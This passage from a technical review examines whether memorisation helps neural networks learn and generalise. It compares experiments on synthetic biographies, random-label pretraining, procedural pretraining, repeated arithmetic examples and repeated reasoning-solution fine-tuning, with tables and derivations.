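An earlier experiment had suggested that rote learning could make facts almost impossible to use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in the same order. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

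The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. They also learned the answers in the question phase. Yet on average they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people. More repetition and larger models didn't solve the problem, even with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the biographies. Changing how the facts appeared in training did:

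| How the model learned the biographies | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies in random order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from a language model's internal states at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had in effect linked the employer to the birth date, city, university and subject that came before it, and a question that gives only the person's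 name doesn't supply those details. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly all the attributes before the text mentioned any of them, so the model had connected the facts directly to the name.

The birth date was a partial exception. It always came right after the name, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it even with a single fixed biography.

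Varied biographies of some people also helped the model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and asked questions only about them in the second phase. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies how to store facts of this kind, and then stored everybody's facts that way.

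*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) derives the training dynamics of a simplified single-layer model. It uses them to explain how rewording the training text lets models recall facts across text formats.

### Why the two results differ

Wu and colleagues' use of pretrained models can't fully explain the difference in results. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) gave fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people to three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. Training on biographies first and questions afterwards again scored more than 38 percentage points lower than mixing the two, although both methods stored the facts successfully.

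The structure of the stored text probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict a person's job from just the name and the words introducing the job, compared with the whole preceding biography. The short version gave 82% of the full text's accuracy in a model from mixed training, but only 48% in a model that had learned the biographies first. In the rote experiment, each string contains only a name and a token for the relation before the answer. The model therefore can't attach the fact to a birth date or a university, and a question supplies the name and relation needed to retrieve it.

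The number of wordings could matter too. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, study a simplified model that stores each fact under one or more equivalent phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from". Question training connects the question format to these phrases. Once it has covered enough of them, the model can also answer questions about facts that were absent from question training. Under their conditions, the error on those facts is at most

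$$R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of equivalent phrases in use, $K$ is the number of phrases under which the model saw each frequent fact, and $n$ is the number of facts in question training. With a single token for the whole relation, $R$ and $K$ are both 1, and 50 facts make the bound practically zero. With 50 phrases and one phrase per fact, the same 50 facts give a bound of about 49.5, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1.

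This helps explain why Wu and colleagues needed so few questions, but not the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 phrases for each attribute but trained on questions about 50,000 people, which puts the bound at only about 0.2%. The theorem assumes that each sentence contains a single fact, while their biographies contained six in a fixed order. Its exact numbers may not apply to larger models, but the comparison suggests that the preceding sentences in each biography caused the failure, rather than a shortage of questions.

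Pretraining probably still helped. The birth date came directly after the name, as the answer nearly does in the rote strings, yet the models trained from scratch answered only a third of the questions about it. Pretraining includes varied texts about many real people, similar to the celebrity biographies. The two experiments also differed in scale, with 500 facts in one and 600,000 in the other. In scoring, Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact answer, while the other test accepted the right name anywhere in the continuation.

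The results for mixed training count against a general rule that models should memorise first. With one biography per person, mixing in questions from the start raised accuracy from 9.7% to 86.6%. The models first learned the answers to the training questions, which helped them memorise the biographies of the same people. They only later connected the biographies with the answers well enough to answer questions about everybody else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past exam questions.

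### Which stored facts support new learning

If how a model stores a fact matters so much, extra repetition shouldn't always make the fact more useful. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) measured this while three language models continued pretraining on new documents. Accuracy on the facts rose early and then often fell, even as the models kept getting better at predicting the text. This shows that the steady gains in the rote experiment don't hold for documents in general, though it doesn't contradict them, since that experiment used short, uniform strings.

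Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran a more direct test in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They started with facts already stored in models, such as which continent a city is on, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. A model might be trained to pair Paris with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra, without any mention of continents. If it then pairs Munich with the crab, it has used its stored knowledge of geography to learn something new.

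Before this training, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear classifier could read the original fact, here the continent, from the model's internal state for the city. Across 70 relations, this measure predicted success on new cases, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after accounting for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the names were, and how many examples and answers there were. Two sets of facts that a model recalls equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they help it learn something else. This result fits the finding that varied biographies make facts both readable from a person's name and usable for answering questions, but it doesn't show that making a fact easier for a classifier to read would make it more useful.

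The animal experiment also fits the scaffolding claim better than rote learning does, because the model has to use an old relation to learn a new one. Mehri and Schütze regard moving from one expression of a relation to another, such as from English "is" to German "ist", as mainly linguistic generalisation. The main result of Wu and colleagues is largely of this kind, because their model learns that a meaningless token stands for a relation it already knew, which lets it retrieve the pairs it has stored.

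## What memorising leaves behind in a network's internal features

The rote-learned facts about Gene Finley and the others were useful later because the questions were about them. A network that memorises random labels, such as "truck" for one photograph of a frog and "ship" for another, can't apply those answers to a later task. If memorising them still helps, the benefit must come from how the training changed the network, so random labels give a purer test of the scaffolding claim.

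Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, trained a network for 200 epochs on randomly labelled video clips of people performing different actions, then trained it on another collection of clips with the correct labels.

| Later task | No pretraining | Random labels first | Correct labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 (6,766 clips) | 17.4% | 18.2% | not tested |
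| UCF-101 (13,320 clips) | 32.9% | 34.6% | not tested |
| Kinetics (about 300,000 clips) | 35.0% | 40.2% | 69.8% |

The two small collections served as pretraining data for each other. For Kinetics, the pretraining data came from a collection of a million videos, and the random-label version used about 40% of them. Pretraining on the correct labels raised accuracy nearly seven times as much as pretraining on random labels.

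Pondenkandath and colleagues reshuffled the labels of one dataset several times during training. The network memorised the first set of labels slowly and the later sets much faster. They concluded that the first round had built a "memorization infrastructure". But the pretrained networks had also trained for longer than the others, so they might have memorised faster simply because their weights had grown.

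### Faster training, but not better final accuracy

Larger weights from pretraining can speed up later training even if the network has learned nothing about images. For example, in a tiny network whose output is $a\cdot b\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $a$ and $b$ are weights, the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. If pretraining has made $a$ 20 times larger, the same error moves $b$ 20 times as far in one update.

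In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel and colleagues controlled for this by scaling each layer back to its initial norm after pretraining, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In one experiment, VGG16, a standard image network, memorised 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels in five classes. It then learned the labels of 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images faster than a network trained from scratch, whether those labels were correct or random. When the labels were correct, however, its final test accuracy was lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

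### How filters come to match the images

Maennel and colleagues propose an explanation that concerns the network's first layer. In many image networks, each filter in this layer covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The filter multiplies each of these 27 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results.

The first principal component of a set of patches is the pattern along which they vary most. In photographs this is roughly overall brightness. The second is the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation, such as a change from light to dark across the patch. In 5-by-5-pixel patches from CIFAR-10, the variance along the first component is more than eight times that along the second. The filters' principal components are likewise the patterns along which their weights vary most from one filter to another.

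Maennel and colleagues prove that when a network trains on random labels, the filters' principal components line up with those of the data. The proof assumes bell-shaped inputs centred on zero and relies on symmetry. Suppose each input has two independent features, brightness and contrast. Reversing the sign of contrast in every training image produces an equally likely dataset, since the labels have nothing to do with contrast. The initial weights are also as likely to be positive as negative. A training run that ends with a filter weight of 2 on brightness and 1 on contrast is therefore exactly as likely as one that ends with 2 and −1. Averaged over all runs, the products of the two weights cancel:

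$$\mathbb E[w_b\,w_c]=\mathbb E[w_b\,(-w_c)]=0$$

So the filters' weights on brightness and contrast are uncorrelated, and both patterns are principal components of the weights as well as of the images.

The theorem doesn't determine how much the filters vary along each pattern. In experiments, the filters varied more along patterns that were stronger in the images, but somewhat less along the very strongest ones. Maennel and colleagues suggest that strong patterns produce larger gradients, but that the strongest would dominate the others if the filters amplified them further.

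The proof does not require the network to memorise anything. It holds after any number of training steps, including the first few, when the network has fitted hardly any labels. Filters also aligned with the images when the labels were correct, probably because a nine-pixel patch contains very little information about what the whole photograph shows.

### The same benefit without memorising

To test whether this alignment caused the faster training, Maennel and colleagues pretrained a small network with one convolutional layer on random labels. They then replaced its filters with new random ones whose weights had the same variances and correlations. The new filters sped up later training almost exactly as much as the originals, although they could not contain information about particular images or labels.

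In another experiment they skipped the pretraining. They took the 16 strongest principal components of the image patches as the first layer's filters, then repeated the calculation on that layer's output to get filters for the second layer, and again for the third. They tested these networks on correctly labelled images:

| Starting filters in all three layers | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps | Training accuracy after 1,000 steps |
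|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Pretrained on random labels | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 16 strongest components | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 16 weakest components | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The calculated filters did at least as well as memorisation on new images. With other weightings of the same 16 components, test accuracy after 1,000 steps was 0.56, so the small lead in the table means little. The pretrained network fit its new training data faster, which suggests that pretraining also had an effect the calculation didn't capture, but this didn't improve its predictions.

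Memorising random labels was therefore only one way to adapt this network's filters to photographs. The stored labels seem to have little effect beyond the training images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels made substantially different predictions on unseen images.

### When memorising slows later learning

Pretraining on random labels can also do harm. When Maennel and colleagues pretrained VGG16 on 50 random classes instead of five, with slightly larger initial weights and fewer epochs, the network learned the next task more slowly than one trained from scratch.

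They trace this to the later layers. Each unit in these networks outputs zero unless its input is positive. As the network memorised, units in the later layers responded to fewer and fewer images, and when the task changed, many stopped responding almost entirely. A unit that outputs zero for every image gets no gradient, so it can't recover, and the network has fewer working units for the new task. Widening the affected layer in a smaller network from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the problem. The early layers may therefore carry over something useful while the later layers hide or reverse the benefit.

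*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports another way that long training on random labels can undo useful structure. It measured how well a network's inner layers align with each other, rather than with the data. This alignment persisted throughout training on correct labels, but on random labels it appeared and then disappeared.

Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varying settings. Pretraining on random labels often made later training faster and rarely made it slower. On ImageNet, ResNet18, a network with shortcuts between layers, gained most consistently. The researchers hadn't scaled its weights back down after pretraining, so weight growth may explain some of those gains. In the ImageNet experiments with the smallest datasets, only ResNet18 benefited.

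### What one epoch of memorising saves

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the benefit more precisely. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then gave it a new set of random labels. They measured speed by the time at which training accuracy on the new labels was rising fastest.

After about the first five epochs of pretraining, each further epoch on the old labels shortened training on the new labels by about one epoch. A network pretrained for 15 epochs therefore fitted the new labels about ten epochs sooner than one pretrained for five. The reduction was roughly the same when the old and new labels belonged to different images.

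Yu and Guth then replaced the pretraining photographs with noise images, in which every pixel had an independent random colour. For a range of pretraining lengths, an epoch on noise saved more than one epoch on the photographs, though the benefit soon levelled off. Alignment with the data can't explain this, because noise varies equally in every direction and so its principal components can't align the filters with the patterns in photographs.

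They also tested whether the network had to memorise the noise to benefit from pretraining. In one version, it saw new noise images in every epoch, so it could not memorise them and its accuracy stayed at chance. Pretraining still sped up the later task, so part of the benefit did not depend on memorisation, but the speed-up was larger when the same images returned every epoch. Both versions used the same number of training steps, which makes the comparison close to the controlled test that the scaffolding claim needs. But the later task was to fit random labels, so the experiment measured how fast the network could memorise, not whether it could generalise.

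Extra training on the same photographs is not enough to produce the earlier benefit. When Yu and Guth gave the photographs new random labels after every epoch, the network later learned more slowly than one with no pretraining. This doesn't prove that memorising the labels caused the benefit, because each new labelling contradicted the last and the network had to keep undoing what it had learned. Fresh noise images created no such conflict.

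To locate the benefit, they kept one type of weight from the pretrained network and reset the others. Keeping only the final layer preserved some of the benefit, but that layer's weights had grown almost 24-fold, and the benefit disappeared once they scaled the weights back to their initial size. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and their benefit survived rescaling. Keeping just the variances and correlations of the convolutional weights preserved some of this benefit, so the statistics that Maennel and colleagues identified explain only part of it.

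This makes the older results harder to interpret. Pondenkandath and colleagues didn't rescale their networks when they reshuffled the labels, so larger weights in the final layer may explain some of the faster memorisation they attributed to an infrastructure.

### Memorisation in self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels, on a task built from the data itself. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct photographs with three quarters of their patches missing. Researchers then keep its encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. To test the encoder on a new task, they often train only a single linear layer on top of it.

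Without labels, Feldman's memorisation score doesn't apply. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, instead compare altered versions of one image, such as different crops. An encoder usually gives these versions more similar representations if it trained on the image. The score is the difference that training on the image makes:

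$$m(x)=\mathbb E\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb E\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

Here $x'$ and $x''$ are altered versions of the image $x$, $d$ is the distance between their representations, $f$ is an encoder trained on $x$, and $g$ is an encoder trained without it. If the average distance is 0.8 for $g$ and 0.5 for $f$, the score is 0.3 before all scores are rescaled to between −1 and 1. As in supervised learning, atypical images scored highest.

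Wang and colleagues removed 20,000 images from an encoder's ImageNet pretraining data, choosing either the most memorised images or random ones, and tested the retrained encoders on several tasks:

| Later task | Nothing removed | Random images removed | Most memorised images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes (accuracy) | 68.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Types of food (accuracy) | 59.0% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
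| Types of flower (accuracy) | 60.1% | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| Labelling each region of a scene (overlap score) | 45.4 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

The loss extends to tasks quite different from the pretraining task, which Feldman's theory of rare examples doesn't cover. But the experiment again works by removing images, so it shows that atypical images are valuable in pretraining, not that memorising them is. ImageNet also includes photographs of food and flowers, so some removed images may have helped with the food and flower tasks simply by resembling the test images.

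Two further experiments keep all the images and restrict memorisation during training. In one, Wang and colleagues penalised the encoder when its representations of altered versions of the same image were too similar. Memorisation and later accuracy both fell as the penalty increased. However, useful representations also need this similarity for images the encoder has never seen, so the penalty could lower accuracy directly. The other experiment used differentially private training, which limits the effect of each image. Average memorisation fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and then 0.11 as the privacy protection became stricter, while accuracy fell from 69% to 54% and then 34%. Such large losses are at least as likely to come from the noise that this method adds as from the reduced memorisation.

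Longer training doesn't explain all the results, but its effects don't support the title's claim either. On CIFAR-10, the encoder's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred epochs while its memorisation kept rising, so the additional memorisation brought no visible benefit. Larger encoders memorised more and performed better, but size could cause both.

### Copying and recall tasks for language models

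Some researchers now train language models on artificial sequences before training them on real text. The tasks include copying a random string and producing brackets that close in the right order. A program can generate endless new examples, so the model gains little by storing particular ones. It has to learn to look back at earlier tokens in its input, which is recall from the prompt rather than memorisation of training examples.

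In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on several kinds of artificial data and then on simple tasks. In the retrieval task, the input listed 30 pairs of symbols, and the model had to give the partner of one symbol.

| Artificial data used first | Retrieval | Addition with reversed digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 76% | 83% |
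| Nested brackets of four kinds | 98% | 36% | 56% |
| Copying | 19% | 43% | 20% |

Pretraining on brackets made the model nearly perfect at retrieval but worse at the other two tasks. Pretraining on copying barely helped with retrieval, though it seems the more obvious preparation. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention layers from the copying model, which move information between tokens, and reset everything else, retrieval accuracy rose by about 80 points. The attention layers had learned something useful that the rest of the network masked, much as the specialised later layers did in the random-label experiments.

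Shuffling the tokens within each artificial sequence removed these gains, so extra training steps on the same symbols were not enough to produce them. Shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, also removed the gains on every task except sorting, where some remained.

The approach also works with real text. The artificial data here required operations such as removing duplicates or merging two lists. After training on only 2.1 million tokens of it, a model with 124 million parameters needed 55% as much web text to predict new text as well as a model without this training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 66% as much.

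Copying has been poor preparation for real text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that training first on a language of repeated strings didn't help, however long that training lasted. Several other languages did help, including two made of brackets, but even these did harm if training on them lasted too long. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that for two of three artificial tasks, the best starting points were models that had learned the task moderately well, not those that had learned it best.

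Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested bracket sequences on models with up to 7 billion parameters. As a control, some models spent the same 500 preliminary steps on ordinary text. The table gives the average change across ten benchmarks, compared with models that had no preliminary phase:

| Model size | Brackets first | Ordinary text first |
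|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 1 billion | +1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 3 billion | +1.3 points | +0.2 points |

The extra steps therefore explain little of the gain. The differences are small and most of the models were trained only once, but the 3-billion-parameter model also reached the same performance with at least 21 billion fewer tokens of ordinary pretraining.

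Earlier researchers had thought that training on nested brackets prepares a model for grammar, because sentences also have nested parts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between the gains in benchmark scores and the models' judgements of grammar. Artificial tasks improved the scores only if they also made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the prompt.

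## Why repeating a few examples can beat seeing many

In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) found that small transformers often learned arithmetic much better when training examples were repeated, even though a program could generate endless new ones. They gave each model the same number of training updates, so models with fewer different examples saw each one more often but did not train for longer.

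### Arithmetic with fewer examples

In one task, the model had to multiply two whole numbers between 1 and 1 million and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, and the tests used new pairs of numbers:

| Different examples | Average times the model saw each | Average accuracy | Models that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
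| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models that kept seeing new examples learned only to answer 0, the most common remainder, which is right about 3% of the time. Repetition helped only within a certain range, because models trained on 10 million examples or fewer overfitted before they learned to multiply.

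The best amount of repetition also depended on how long training lasted. In a second task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the score was how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could recognise. After 30 million training examples, models trained on only 1 million or 5 million different pairs scored 20, while the others scored 13. The models trained on 1 million pairs then stopped improving at 21. After a billion training examples, models trained on 25 million pairs scored 62, while those that always saw new pairs scored 27.

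Charton and Kempe then tried repeating only part of the data. For the divisor task, they picked 50,000 pairs at random from a set of 100 million, and drew a quarter of the 600 million training examples from those 50,000. Each of these pairs appeared about 3,000 times, while each of the others appeared four or five times. This raised the score from 27 to 69. On the multiplication task, the same approach let 15 of 26 models reach 99% accuracy even when all the other examples were new.

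Choosing easy or unusual pairs to repeat brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random. Replacing the repeated pairs with others after each had appeared 25 times also made little difference, so the repeated set did not need to stay fixed. But every update had to mix repeated and other examples. When each batch of 64 came entirely from one group, the divisor score never rose above 15.

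These comparisons rule out longer training as the explanation. Charton and Kempe conclude that "repetition, and possibly memorization, fosters learning", but they did not measure how much the models memorised, so the comparisons don't show that memorisation was responsible.

### Chance patterns in small samples

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, also found that networks can learn faster from a smaller dataset, even when its examples are repeated no more often than those in a larger one. In their main task, each input was a list of 20 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label was the product of six of them, which the network had to identify. They used the whole dataset for every update, so after 1,000 updates a network had seen every example 1,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. The network learned the task in about 1,500 updates with 16,384 examples,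 but needed more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

The proposed explanation is that larger weights in one layer speed up learning in another, an effect that also complicated the random-label experiments. In the networks studied, the first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but it learns slowly while the output weights are small. Chance patterns in a small sample make the output weights grow sooner, which speeds up learning in the first layer.

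Liu and colleagues prove this for a simplified network with $d$ inputs, trained first on a small sample of $N$ examples. Early in training, chance patterns in the sample push the output weight with a strength of roughly $1/\sqrt N$, while the real pattern in the full data pushes it with a strength of about $1/d$. With 100 inputs and a sample of 400, these are 0.05 and 0.01, so the output weight grows about five times as fast on the small sample. The network can then switch to the full data and learn the real pattern more quickly.

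If this is right, the small sample should help even when its labels are meaningless. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a small set with random labels, then on a large set with correct ones. The random labels sped up learning about as much as true labels did. Choosing better initial sizes for the layers also closed the gap between small and large datasets in simple networks, and narrowed it in transformers. The benefit did not depend on the stored answers, as with the image filters that random labels produced.

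This doesn't settle what happened in every experiment by Charton and Kempe, since adjusting the transformers did not always remove the advantage of repetition. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) offers another theory, in which taking each gradient step twice on the same data can help a network learn functions that are hard to learn in a single pass. Liu and colleagues point out that theories of this kind can't explain an advantage that remains when both datasets are repeated equally often. They don't expect the effect in most ordinary text, but think it may matter for structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

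### Fewer worked solutions, more epochs

Developers often teach a language model to reason by fine-tuning it on long worked solutions written by a stronger model. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared training on many such solutions with repeating fewer of them, keeping the number of updates fixed. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) Each update used one solution, so 51,200 updates could mean one epoch, or full pass, through 51,200 solutions or 32 epochs through 1,600.

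They tested three pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy across these tests after 51,200 updates. The last column gives the share of tokens in the training solutions that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly from the true preceding text.

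| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens correct (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% | 76% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 23% | 19% | 16% | 79% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 28% | 25% | 22% | 84% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% | 92% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 39% | 38% | 26% | 98% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% | 100% |
| 64 | 800 | 39% | 34% | 19% | 100% |
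| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 solutions but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200, with the same number of updates. The smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, so the one-epoch model was trained on every solution the 32-epoch model was, plus another 49,600.

The last column reflects both memorisation and general skill. A model that has seen each solution once gets 76% of the tokens right, and much of that accuracy must come from its general ability to predict text. The rise to 100% suggests an average memorisation score of very roughly 0.24 per token.

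Accuracy on new problems levelled off as the model approached full memorisation. Olmo3-7B gained about 19 points while its token accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, and only about two more after that. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 29% with 8 epochs, when it predicted 96% of the training tokens, and fell to 12% by 128 epochs. Because the update budget was fixed, more epochs meant fewer solutions, so Qwen3-4B's decline could come from having only 400 solutions to learn from, from repeating them too often, or from both.

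Loss on held-out solutions written by another model rose with the number of epochs. This would normally be a sign of overfitting, but the model solved more problems. Repeating 200 solutions also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less than training on new solutions for the same number of updates.

The solutions did not even have to be right. Kopiczko and colleagues separated solutions from another teacher model by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on one group or the other:

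| Training solutions | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 23% | 37% | 34% |
| Wrong final answer | 29% | 40% | 33% |

They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which might make up for the errors. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many sound steps. Either way, the benefit can't have come from storing correct answers.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. All the runs had 640 updates. Training for eight epochs on 2,500 solutions gave higher scores than one epoch on 20,000 in eight of nine benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (62% to 48%). More data still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. Eight epochs on all 20,000 solutions raised the AIME score to 66%, though each update then processed eight times as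 many solutions.

### Learning to finish an answer

One-epoch models often failed because they never stopped writing. Across the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its outputs after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. The others reached the limit of 30,000 tokens and usually had no final answer to mark. Kopiczko and colleagues give a breakdown for GPQA, where the model answered 198 questions four times each:

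| Epochs | Different solutions | Outputs finished | Correct, of all outputs | Correct, of finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy over all outputs is the share that finished multiplied by the accuracy of those that finished. If the one-epoch model had finished 99% of its outputs with the same 43% accuracy, it would have scored about 42%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. Learning to finish can therefore account for the whole gain on this test.

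However, the one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case the 16-epoch model would need better reasoning to keep about the same accuracy while finishing nearly everything. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more outputs and got 212 more right, or 39% of the additional outputs, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So it was doing more than stopping and picking a letter, but the breakdown doesn't show whether it had learned to reason better or could already reason this well.

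Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may draw out an ability the model already has from pretraining. This would explain why a few hundred solutions are enough and why wrong ones work. Ren and colleagues' observations also fit this explanation. Early in training, their models wrote very long answers and did worse on many tests. With more training, the answers became shorter and more often right.

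The learning rate is unlikely to explain why repetition won. Kopiczko and colleagues picked the rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 solutions and used it for every run, which should have favoured the one-epoch run. The rate might explain some of the decline in the Qwen models at 64 and 128 epochs, since nobody tuned it for those runs.

It is unclear whether memorisation itself helps. The paper reports that performance stops improving at about the point when the model has memorised its training data, but identifies no definitive cause. Repetition could teach a model to finish its answers and also make it memorise the solutions, without the memorisation contributing to the improvement. One could test this by giving the model a new solution to the same problem in every epoch.

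### Memorised puzzles and unseen ones

Short answers avoid the problem of unfinished outputs. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob must be lying, so Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says that exactly one of them is a knight, the answer reverses. A model that has only stored the answer to the first puzzle will get the second one wrong.

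Xie and colleagues measured memorisation by making such changes to puzzles that a model could solve:

$$\text{LiMem}=\frac{\text{puzzles solved}-\text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

If a model solves all 100 of its training puzzles but only 50 after each is changed slightly, the score is 0.5. Unlike the memorisation score, this score doesn't compare the model with one trained without the puzzle, so it can also reflect fragile reasoning.

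Researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for five, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. On puzzles with eight people, the LiMem memorisation score was about 0.5, so the models failed on slight variations of many puzzles they had apparently mastered. Changing the logic of a puzzle caused more failures than rewording it.

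Yet the models also got better at new puzzles, even when they had trained only on answers without reasoning steps. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After GPT-4o-mini had trained on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, it solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. A model that has learned invented facts by rote can answer a new question by retrieving a stored answer, but that can't explain the improvement here.

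Memorisation and consistency could increase together. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 training puzzles early on and can still solve 8 of those after they are changed, which gives a LiMem score of 0.32. Later it solves all 100, and can still solve 50 after they are changed. The score has risen to 0.5, and the share of solved puzzles it can still solve after a change has risen from 20% to 50%. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama3-8B as training went on.

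Llama3-8B also improved when every training answer was wrong about at least one person in the puzzle. The model may have learned from the rest of each answer, which could still be right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training answers contained errors, but it could when at most half did.

These results show that a model can memorise puzzles and learn to solve new ones at the same time. Both increased with the number of epochs, and the longer runs also had more updates, so the results don't show that memorising puzzles helps the model solve new ones.

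### Equal at first, fragile later

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) ran a version of the missing test, using new solutions to the same problems. Sheikh also asked what happens when training then continues on something else, as it often does in practice.

Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model that already solved 94.7% of the mathematics test problems when made to reason first. Otherwise, it reasoned before only 39% of its answers. Sheikh trained three copies on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, with 140 updates each, and all three then reasoned before every answer. Sheikh then trained the copies for one more epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

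| Solutions used in training | Problems | Average times the model saw each solution | Accuracy after reasoning training | Accuracy after the further epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one for each problem | 579 | 7.7 | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| One for each problem, shown once | 4,480 | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| A new one at every visit | 579 | 1 | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The copies scored almost the same after the reasoning training. In the further epoch, the copy trained on repeated solutions lost 9.4 points, while the one that had seen each solution once gained 0.2. A harsher test used 20 updates on the same kind of instructions at three times the learning rate. The copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other two stayed near 95%.

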